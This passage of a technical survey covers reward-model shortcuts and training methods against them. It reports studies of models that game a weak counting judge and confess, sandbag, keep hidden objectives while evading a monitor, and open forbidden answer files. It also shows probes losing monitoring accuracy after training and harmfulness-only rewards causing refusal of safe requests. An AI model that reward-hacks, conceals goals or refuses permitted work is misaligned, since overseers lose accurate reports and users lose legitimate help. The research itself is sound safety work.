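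The average gold score rose by 1.5 when seven-billion-parameter reward models were trained with the text-generation loss, and by only 0.5 without it. In the PPO tests, which optimised more strongly against the reward models, the gold scores of the ordinary reward models began to fall early in training while their own scores kept rising. Both scores rose with GRM. GRM also continued to perform well when the researchers reversed a random 25% of the preference labels.

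These results show that the loss makes a reward model agree better with the gold model, but the gold model may itself use shortcuts. The gold model had seven billion parameters and was trained on the full version of the same preference dataset. Ye and colleagues later listed what appears to be the same model in their results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses as well as their content. On the benchmark's Hard pairs, where superficial cues are least reliable, that model was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of GRM's improvement could therefore come from imitating the gold model's preference for a certain style.

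GRM was a strong reward model in its time. An eight-billion-parameter version scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a model with the same base and data but no text-generation loss. GRM scores 68.2% on RM-Bench, below the 72.2% that Liu and colleagues later got from Qwen3-8B, a newer base model, with the ordinary preference loss alone.

### PRISM and named shortcuts

The method of Ye and colleagues, called PRISM, targets particular shortcuts. It measures each one as a number for every response. A character count gives the length, the share of distinct words gives lexical diversity, and GPT-4o, another language model, rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss is

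L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − λ₁·K) + λ₂·R

K measures how similar the two responses are in their shortcut features:

K = Σ_j a_j·exp(−(d_j/ω_j)²)

where d_j is the difference between them in feature j, ω_j sets how large a difference counts as large, and the weights a_j add up to 1. K is close to 1 if the responses have similar length, tone and so on, and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Subtracting it from the margin makes training put more weight on pairs that the shortcuts can't decide.

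R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each shortcut feature across a batch of responses. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with sycophancy, these features add 0.25 and 0.04 to R. R therefore penalises a reward model that tends to score longer responses higher.

Ye and colleagues derive K from the mathematics of invariance, treating a change such as lengthening a response as a transformation that should not affect the reward. K's effect must be small in practice, because λ₁ rises to at most 0.1. At that value, the gradient from a pair of similar responses increases by about 5% when the model still scores them equally, and never by more than 11%. Most of any reduction in shortcuts therefore probably comes from R.

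On RM-Bench, the ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero. PRISM therefore succeeded on new data, although its loss had penalised much the same correlations in training. The model may still rely on length, since a reward model's scores can have no overall correlation with length even if it prefers the longer of two otherwise identical responses.

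Ye and colleagues also used PRISM's scores to choose the best of eight responses and, separately, to label data for DPO training. In both cases, the models won more comparisons against GPT-4 than models that used an ordinary reward model, and their responses were of moderate length.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench to GRM's 87.0%, and 71.0% on RM-Bench to GRM's 68.2%. PRISM's 71.0% doesn't match its component scores, which average 73.1% across the four subjects and 71.3% across the three difficulty levels. More importantly, GRM did slightly better on the Hard pairs, at 48.6% to PRISM's 46.9%. PRISM's largest advantage was on the Easy pairs, at 90.6% to 83.5%, where a preference for polished style does the least harm. The two models also used different versions of Llama as their base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

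PRISM requires designers to name each shortcut in advance and find a way to measure it, although nobody has to label the training pairs by hand. A poorly chosen feature could do harm. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness among the features, but helpfulness is presumably part of what the raters were supposed to reward, so penalising its correlation with the score works against the intended goal. Penalising length has the same problem to some extent, because a longer answer is sometimes better for being more complete.

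### DynaCF and counterfactual edits

DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, tests how much the reward model relies on surface features while it trains. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each chosen response by removing headings and bullet points, shortening repetitive text, deleting filler, or replacing confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, the edited version must keep all the numbers and most of the original words.

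Let m be the margin between the original chosen response and the rejected one, and let m_k be the margin after edit k. With K edits, the sensitivity of the pair is

s = (1/K)·Σ_k |m − m_k| + μ·(share of edits with m_k < 0)

The second term adds a penalty when an edit reverses the model's preference. The pair's weight in training is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

and the loss is the average of w·L_reward. Suppose the margin is 0.8 and drops to 0.5 when the bullet points disappear. The sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the margin drops to −0.2 instead, the sensitivity is at least 1, and the weight falls to 0.1. Whereas Just Train Twice adds weight to an early model's mistakes, DynaCF mostly reduces the weight of examples that the current model gets right with the help of presentation.

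Liu and colleagues trained reward models on top of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percent, with the earlier methods for reference.

| Reward model | Base model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | Llama 3, 8B | 83.5 | 48.6 | 68.2 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.1, 8B | 90.6 | 46.9 | 71.0 |
| Preference loss only | Qwen3-4B | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
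| Preference loss only | Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

DynaCF improved accuracy mainly on the Hard pairs and hardly changed it on the Easy ones, as one would expect if the model relied less on presentation. But the smaller model's accuracy on the Hard pairs rose only to chance level. The gains were smaller on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where the overall score rose from 63.5% to 66.1% for the smaller model and from 67.9% to 68.0% for the larger. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

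After training with DynaCF, edits changed the margin less and reversed fewer preferences. This is more direct evidence about reliance on shortcuts than PRISM's correlations, because it shows how the score changes when the feature changes. However, the edits appear to be the same kinds used in training, so the result may not extend to other shortcuts.

When the researchers calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. The untrained reward model had not yet learned any shortcuts, so its scores identified the wrong pairs. Accuracy rose steadily as they recalculated the scores more often. Scoring the edited responses adds about 12% to the computation needed for training.

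DynaCF changes the weights in the main loss and adds no auxiliary loss. Liu and colleagues also tried adding one that trained the reward model to prefer the edited chosen response to the rejected one. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the added loss had more weight. This is surprising, because such pairs look like good examples for teaching the model to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Perhaps the editing rules sometimes removed useful content, in which case the added loss taught the model to prefer a damaged answer. A bad edit does less harm in DynaCF, where it only lowers the pair's weight.

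DynaCF's editing rules specify the candidate shortcuts (length, formatting, verbosity and tone), but nobody has to label which pairs contain a shortcut or how strongly the model relies on it. A rule can delete a flattering phrase, but it can't easily remove agreement with a user's mistaken claim without changing the content of the answer. DynaCF therefore mostly doesn't address that kind of sycophancy, and researchers have tried penalising internal concepts instead. Treating each shortcut separately may also miss connections between them. Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it received no reward for sycophancy.

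### Confessions with their own reward

A model can also be trained to report when it takes a shortcut. It can minimise the loss on this auxiliary task whether or not it takes the shortcut, as long as it reports accurately. We should therefore expect this training to change what the model discloses, and to reduce shortcut use only as a side effect.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often they mention those hints in their written reasoning.

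OpenAI researchers have trained models to write confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and adds to the results of an earlier paper. After answering, the model lists what its answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards this confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it admits to having cheated, because training would favour concealment if admissions reduced that reward.

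Barak and colleagues use an example to argue that a model would learn to confess honestly rather than deceive the second judge, which scores its confessions. Suppose that on a difficult programming task, the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the first judge with a program that only appears to work. Cheating then earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. Suppose a false confession would also trick the second judge 50% of the time. An honest confession earns more than a false one if the second judge accepts it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy to achieve because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

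They tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at detecting failures as training went on. The same judge also rewarded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, with the model reporting its cheating while continuing to cheat.

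On other tests, training made the model considerably more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Training had little effect when there was nothing to confess, because the model already rarely made false admissions. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

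Confessions may be better at revealing deliberate cheating than shortcuts. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse when given the model's confession than when given its written reasoning. Barak and colleagues also found that models are less likely to confess when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally. A model that has learned to prefer long answers may not represent this as a fault, and so may have nothing to confess. The researchers describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

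### Admitting mistakes and naming cues

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, with no separate reward, to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The assistant answered a factual question correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

The test was very different from the training. The model carried out a long task for a user. Its instructions gave it a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

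The F1 score for detection is 1 only if the model admits to every hidden objective and every admission is true. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original. But the fine-tuned model carried out the hidden objectives about as often as before and was just as good at evading a monitor.

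Further experiments suggest why the effect spread so far. When the false answers appeared in the conversation but the model was trained only on the admissions, it later revealed no details. The effect seems to have depended on training the model to admit mistakes that it would make itself. The admissions also had to agree with what the model believed. Training it to call its answers false on hard questions that it consistently got wrong mostly removed the benefit, even though the answers were false.

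This result has two limitations as evidence about shortcuts. First, the fine-tuned model followed its system instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%), so some of its openness may come from ignoring the order to keep a secret. Second, the model could read its hidden objective in its instructions, whereas a shortcut learned in training is not written there. Li, Phuong and Tan warn that a model may pursue a learned objective without being able to describe it.

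*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this case because reinforcement learning gave the models an incentive to exploit a cue. Turpin and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to state in their written reasoning when a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, had influenced them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for giving wrong answers that new kinds of cue pointed to.

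*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025) reports that this training raised transparency from 11% to 94%. The summary comes from Scale AI, whose researchers did the work. Models still earned reward by using the cues, so the training gave them no reason to stop. Siegel and Turpin say the aim is to get a model to admit reward hacking, not to prevent it.

Such reports could still help designers reduce a shortcut indirectly. If a report states that the model followed a hint, designers can correct the reward or collect examples in which the hint is wrong. Reports would also be useful after training, because reward hacking can persist through later safety training. But penalising every confessed shortcut would undo the separation of rewards that the confession method depends on.

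## Does supervising a model's reasons change what it relies on?

Penalising a model for using the wrong evidence can stop it from relying on a shortcut, even when the shortcut gives the right answer on every training example. But training a model to give explanations that look right often improves its explanations more than its behaviour.

### A penalty on explanations

An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel, a score for how much it affected the model's answer. Explanation-guided learning adds a loss that compares this map with a region a person has marked:

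L = L_task + λ·L_exp(E(x), M)

Here E(x) is the attribution map for input x, M is the marked region, and L_exp rises when they disagree.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced an early version. Their map is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly. For each example, the penalty is

Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

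where A_d is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k. The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant places. It doesn't try to enlarge them in relevant ones, because a confident classifier can have small gradients even for the evidence it uses.

This penalty acts on the main output, unlike an auxiliary task with its own head. In the earlier two-feature example, the gradient of the output with respect to the spurious feature is w_s·a_s. The squared gradient is therefore 1 for a head that uses only the shortcut and 0 for a head that uses only the core feature. Both heads fit the training data, but only the one that uses the core feature minimises the penalty.

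Ross and colleagues trained networks on tiny coloured images that two rules classified equally well, so the labels could not distinguish the rules. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three top-middle pixels all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary networks consistently learned the corner rule, but networks penalised for using the corners learned the other rule. Marking the corners in 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to cause this change if every training batch included some of the marked images.

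In another experiment, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each picture in a dataset of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. Penalising the network for using the squares restored its test accuracy to roughly the level the same network reached on digits without squares (96%).

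Designers can't use validation data to choose the penalty's strength, λ, if that data contains the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, designers can train a series of networks, each penalised for using the inputs that earlier ones used most. On the digits with squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy. Like DivDis, this method gives a person several rules to choose from, but unlike DivDis, it needs no unlabelled examples. Some later networks went back to using the squares, so someone has to check each one.

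### When random regions work as well

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, it can say "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is, because most bananas are yellow. The VQA-CP dataset makes such guesses fail by changing how common each answer is between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 percentage points by training models to be more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant.

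In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated this training with the wrong regions. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Marked by people as relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, redrawn on each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

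The gain evidently did not come from the model using the right image regions. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which suggests that the added losses helped by making the model rely less on patterns in the questions. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with a loss that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training set, this loss raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stayed the same, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

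The regions marked as relevant may also have been inaccurate. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that a common way of matching regions to objects by location marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant in one dataset, while matching by meaning marks 2.6. It also argues that tests include many questions whose relevant objects are missing from the model's visual input. These problems could explain why correct regions added so little, but not why random ones helped.

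In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined four losses based on regions that people had marked. This improved accuracy under a changed answer distribution by up to 4.7 points on one dataset, and random regions did not produce the same gain. Answers were also more accurate when the explanation agreed with people's marks, but only if the explanation was faithful, meaning that it reflected what the model used.

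### Testing the four losses separately

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, adapted these four losses to image classification and tested them one at a time. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, so even at 95%, about 1,000 images could help a network distinguish the garment from the shortcut. The networks were a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer.

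| Loss | What it trains the network to do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the garment when everything else is blank | CrossEntropy(f(x_garment), y) |
| Uncertainty | Give every class equal probability when the garment is covered | KL(f(x_covered), uniform) |
| Invariance | Keep attribution outside the garment low | ‖E(x)·(1 − M)‖₁ |
| Alignment | Match the attribution map to the garment's outline | 1 − cos(E(x), M) |

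The sufficiency and uncertainty losses change the network's input images, while the invariance and alignment losses (the attribution penalties) constrain its explanation. This difference mattered most. When the shortcut became random, sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the attribution penalties. But the attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, much more than sufficiency did. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy, and the gains from the four losses did not add up when they were combined.

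Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by showing the networks images containing only the garment or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background, sufficiency improved accuracy on the garment-only images and made the shortcut less useful to the network. It worked less well for tints, because a tint also colours the garment and so remains when everything else is blank.

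A garment on a blank background works much like a distinguishing example, because a network that relies on the corner square can't classify the garment when the square is missing. The most successful of the four losses therefore uses the marked region to make new training data rather than to supervise explanations.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because for each condition the researchers reported the loss weight that gave the highest accuracy on images with random shortcuts. Designers would need such images to find that weight. Some of the gains also came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, as one would expect if the network used the shortcut less.

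### Why a better explanation can leave the rule unchanged

An input gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but a shortcut may affect the output only when the change is larger. Suppose a network's output is tanh(10s), where the spurious feature s is always +1 or −1. At both values the gradient is less than one ten-millionth, so a penalty on the gradient is almost zero, but flipping s moves the output from almost +1 to almost −1. A network can therefore keep the penalty low by flattening its response around the training examples while still relying on the shortcut.

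The clothing results fit this explanation. Penalising the input gradient clearly improved other gradient-based maps, but had weaker and less consistent effects on maps made by hiding parts of the image. If the network had largely stopped using the background, both kinds of map should show it.

The marked region can also contain the shortcut, as it does when the shortcut is a tint. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility for chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on data where 90% of the diseased patients were X-rayed from one direction, then reversed the pattern in the test data. They measured how much each attribution map overlapped the region an expert had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1.

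| Training | AUC for pneumonia | Overlap with marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance, so the ordinary network was relying on the direction of the X-ray. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the marked region and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal state. It improved diagnosis the most, although its maps matched the experts' markings slightly less closely than the ordinary network's did. GradMask produced the best maps but diagnosed pneumonia no better than chance.

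ActDiff was also risky to use by default, because it reduced AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the direction of the X-ray was unrelated to the disease. Viviano and colleagues found a strong link between better saliency maps and better generalisation only on artificial images, where the shortcut was in a separate part of the image.

Even when training changes the decision rule, it may change the explanation more. In one of the clothing experiments, training with all four losses made a network more accurate under shift and less able to use the corner square alone. Its attribution maps highlighted the garment more, but they became less accurate at showing which pixels would change its output. This limits the use of attribution maps for detecting shortcuts, especially after training has optimised the maps themselves.

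### Penalising reliance on an internal concept

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describe a method they call reliance shaping. It penalises a model's reliance on its internal representation of a concept, so nobody has to draw a region around the concept, which is impossible for a tint or for flattery.

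Let z be the model's internal state at some layer, and s(z) the output computed from it, such as the score for a class. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction in which z changes when the unwanted concept changes. The loss is

L = L_task + λ·E[ν(z, v)²]

where E is the average over examples and ν measures how much the output responds to the concept. The simplest version is

ν(z, v) = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩

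which is the rate at which the output changes as the state moves along v. Another version, called gradient × input, multiplies this rate by ⟨z, v⟩, the amount of the concept in the current state. A third, called shuffle, gives the state another example's amount of the concept and measures how far the output moves. Because shuffle tests larger changes, a locally flat response is less likely to hide the model's reliance.

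For a linear output s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, the simplest penalty is ⟨w, v⟩², where v is the concept direction. If w = (2, 3) and v = (0, 1), the penalty is 9. Training can bring it to zero by changing w to (2, 0), so the output no longer relies on the concept even though z still encodes it.

Fel and colleagues tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, in which all 2,066 training birds appeared on the background that matched their class. To find the background direction without labelling the birds, they showed each of 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the differences between the two internal states. When they trained all of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, worst-group accuracy over three runs averaged 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties, depending on which penalty they applied to its last layer.

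This is a very large gain on data with no distinguishing examples. The missing information came from the 64 pairs, which showed which part of the internal state represented the background. A useful comparison would be to label those 64 birds and add their pictures to ordinary training, since half of the pictures would be distinguishing examples.

The penalty works only if v still points at the concept. When the researchers kept v fixed, DINOv2 gradually encoded the background in another direction, which the penalty didn't cover. They therefore recalculated v every 100 training steps in the main experiments.

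Worst-group accuracy also depended on how v was found. With DINOv2 frozen, it was about 90% when v was the difference between average states, but only about 80% when v came from a probe trained to detect the background. A probe can use any feature that improves detection, including features that only cancel noise, so its direction may differ from the direction in which the state changes when the background changes.

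### Finding the concept automatically

Someone has to identify the concept before the penalty can act on it. Fel and colleagues tried to automate this step for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so the classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

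The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many simpler features, and kept the 120 features that best predicted the diagnosis. A language model then described what each feature responded to and rated how likely it was to be spurious. One version of the model's instructions mentioned tubes and drains. The other described spurious features only as cues that were not evidence of the disease, and with this version the model also picked out text markers and image borders.

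Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced data. Penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. But each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, and small differences from balanced training mean little. Automation removed the need to name the shortcut in advance, but the team chose its settings on validation patients whose drain status it knew, so the method still needed data that could reveal whether the correction had worked.

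### Sycophancy in preference training

Reliance shaping can target sycophancy, as can the reward-model penalties described earlier, but it works on an internal direction instead of a rating of the text. Fel and colleagues used it while training language models with DPO.

The experiments used the open OLMo models. In most of OLMo 3's preference data, a strong model wrote the preferred response and a much weaker one wrote the rejected response. DPO on these pairs makes OLMo 3 considerably more sycophantic. Yet a language-model judge classed fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. This is probably because the stronger model is also much more sycophantic than the weaker one, and training on the differences between the two passes this tendency on. Because so few responses are openly sycophantic, designers cannot easily remove the cause from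 the data.

The sycophancy test measures how often OLMo changes its answer to a factual multiple-choice question after the user insists that the answer is wrong. In the penalty, s is the margin by which OLMo favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The researchers found the sycophancy direction in the pre-DPO model.

With gradient × input, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as before DPO and kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. Filtering the data and adjusting the reward for individual responses did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

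The shuffle version of the penalty did well on Waterbirds but failed here, so a good result in one setting doesn't show which penalty to use in another. The successful version only kept sycophancy from increasing during DPO and left whatever sycophancy the model already had. The test covers only giving way under pressure, not flattery or agreement in general.

Goodfire evaluated its own method in all of these experiments. Independent tests would help, particularly because Dembinsky and colleagues found that combining the *VisFIS* losses did not consistently bring the benefits the original paper reported.

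### Penalising what a model expresses

The same paper also studies expression shaping, which penalises a model when a concept appears in its output or internal state, whether or not the concept influences a decision. In reinforcement learning, a probe can score each attempt for the unwanted concept, and designers subtract that score from the reward.

Fel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on problems that required combining numbers to reach a target. The model was told not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When a penalty was added to the training, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems without doing so. The change carried over to chess puzzles it had not trained on, where it opened a forbidden answer file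 in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model.

This is evidence that a better reward can prevent reward hacking, not that an auxiliary loss changes which features a model prefers under the same reward. The number task also had a shortcut that the penalty did not discourage. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the target was always the lowest number in it. Some of the honest solutions may have relied on this pattern.

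Penalising what a model expresses can also go too far. In another experiment, the reward depended only on a harmfulness score, and harmful compliance on one test fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored well.

### Whether a probe still works after training

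Fel and colleagues found that using a probe to train a model can make that probe unreliable for monitoring the model afterwards, even when the model still encodes the concept. On the number task, the probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% when training could directly change the internal state that the probe read. Guessing would give 50%. When the probe's score only adjusted the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%.

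A newly fitted probe recovered the concept in most settings, with 97% to 98% accuracy on the number task. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy, while a new probe detected it perfectly. Designers therefore shouldn't treat a low reading from the original probe as evidence that a concept has gone. They need to fit a new probe to the trained model and test the model's behaviour separately.

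The Waterbirds experiments show why both checks matter. With some penalties, DINOv2 largely stopped relying on the background, but the original direction still detected it almost perfectly. With others, even a more flexible new probe could no longer find the background, which suggests that DINOv2 had stopped encoding it. Worst-group accuracy was above 90% in both cases. Fel and colleagues leave open whether concepts will remain as easy to recover in the largest models and after longer training.

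## How is shortcut reliance detected?

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. Probes and explanations give weaker evidence of reliance, but they can help when nobody knows which feature to change.

### Swapping the suspected cue

Suppose we want to know whether a bird classifier relies on the background. We cut 100 new waterbirds out of their photographs and paste each one first onto water and then onto land. The invented results are:

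| | Answers "waterbird" on land | Answers "landbird" on land |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "waterbird" on water | 58 | 37 |
| Answers "landbird" on water | 2 | 3 |

The classifier recognises 95 of the birds on water and 60 on land. Its answer changes for 39 birds, and for 37 of them it changes to match the background. As a control, we paste each bird onto a second water background. If only 4 answers change, cutting and pasting explains little of the effect.

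The classifier recognised 58 birds on both backgrounds, which suggests that it uses the bird as well as the background. We can check this by keeping the background and replacing each waterbird with a landbird. A classifier that used only the background would give the same answer for both birds.

A small test can easily miss a weak shortcut. If a shortcut changes 5% of answers, a test with 20 pictures has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no changes. With 100 pictures, the chance is 0.6%.

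Removing a cue is often easier than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret. A photograph with a blank background looks unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier may fail just because the picture is unfamiliar. In a swap, the bird and the background are both familiar and only the combination is new. The crossed tests of robot policies had this advantage.

Both kinds of test require someone to suspect the cue. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents more broadly, without targeting a specific cue. They built HackAtari, a set of variations on Atari games, and tested agents on simplified versions of the games the agents had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, but humans' did not. Blüml and colleagues attribute the agents' drop to shortcuts, and greater difficulty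 can't explain it because the new versions were easier. But a lower score doesn't identify the shortcut, and it doesn't show whether the agent lost an ability or pursued the wrong goal.

### Choosing between two proxy goals

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent was not pursuing it. The agent might instead have learned one of two proxy goals, moving right or going to the wall at the end of the level. These goals lead to the same actions as long as the wall stops the agent.

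Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether their agent's goal was to be at the wall or to move right. An agent with the first goal should stop at the wall, or come back after passing through it. Their agent kept moving right every time it reached the wall (n = 114), so its proxy goal was to move right.

They also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how much reward to expect from each state. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, which chooses actions. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

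When the wall was permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through the wall, close to where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept going. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, although they trained together on the same reward. Someone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. The result also suggests that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

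### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares how well a mixture of goal-pursuing agents and a mixture of unoptimised "devices" explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability of the behaviour under each mixture in a grid world where an agent can move up, down, left or right. They treated each accessible square as a possible goal, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere.

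They generated four kinds of trajectory. The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
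| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the logarithms differ by 15.9, so the trajectory is about 8 million (e^15.9) times as probable under the agent mixture. The policy in this row has kept its abilities but is heading for the wrong place. The policy in the third row had memorised a route and acted at random elsewhere, and the calculation correctly classifies it as a device.

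The policies in the second and fourth rows both count as goal-directed, which is why the definition also requires low reward.

The same calculation can estimate which goal a policy is pursuing. If η(R) is the probability of goal R before seeing any behaviour, the probability of R after seeing behaviour τ is proportional to p(τ | R)·η(R). If a policy repeatedly walks to an empty corner, reaching that corner becomes the most probable goal.

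This method works only for goals on the list. To use it in CoinRun, someone would have to list both "move right" and "reach the wall", and ordinary levels would still not distinguish them. The permeable wall distinguished them without any calculation. In complex environments, where the calculation is intractable, a well-chosen behavioural test is more practical.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

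A model has to encode a feature to rely on it, but the part of the model that produces the answer may not use a feature that the rest encodes.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained separate networks to detect three kinds of finding in chest X-rays. They then froze each network's body and trained a new linear layer to predict the patient's age. These layers' predictions were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. The diagnostic networks had therefore learned something about age without being trained to.

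Probes can also give nearly the same result for a network with a shortcut and one without. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair. In the biased training set, 9,950 of 10,000 photographs showed either blond women or men who were not blond. A probe identified gender from the biased network's features with an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for a network trained on more balanced data, even though the second network had substantially higher worst-group accuracy.

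In networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the AUC for predicting the patient's sex was 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the one trained on balanced data. The difference was larger with another network design (0.877 and 0.758), so balancing the data sometimes also reduces how strongly a network encodes sex. But a high AUC alone would not have identified the biased networks.

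A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a more flexible or newly fitted probe might succeed.

### Shortcut testing with an auxiliary task

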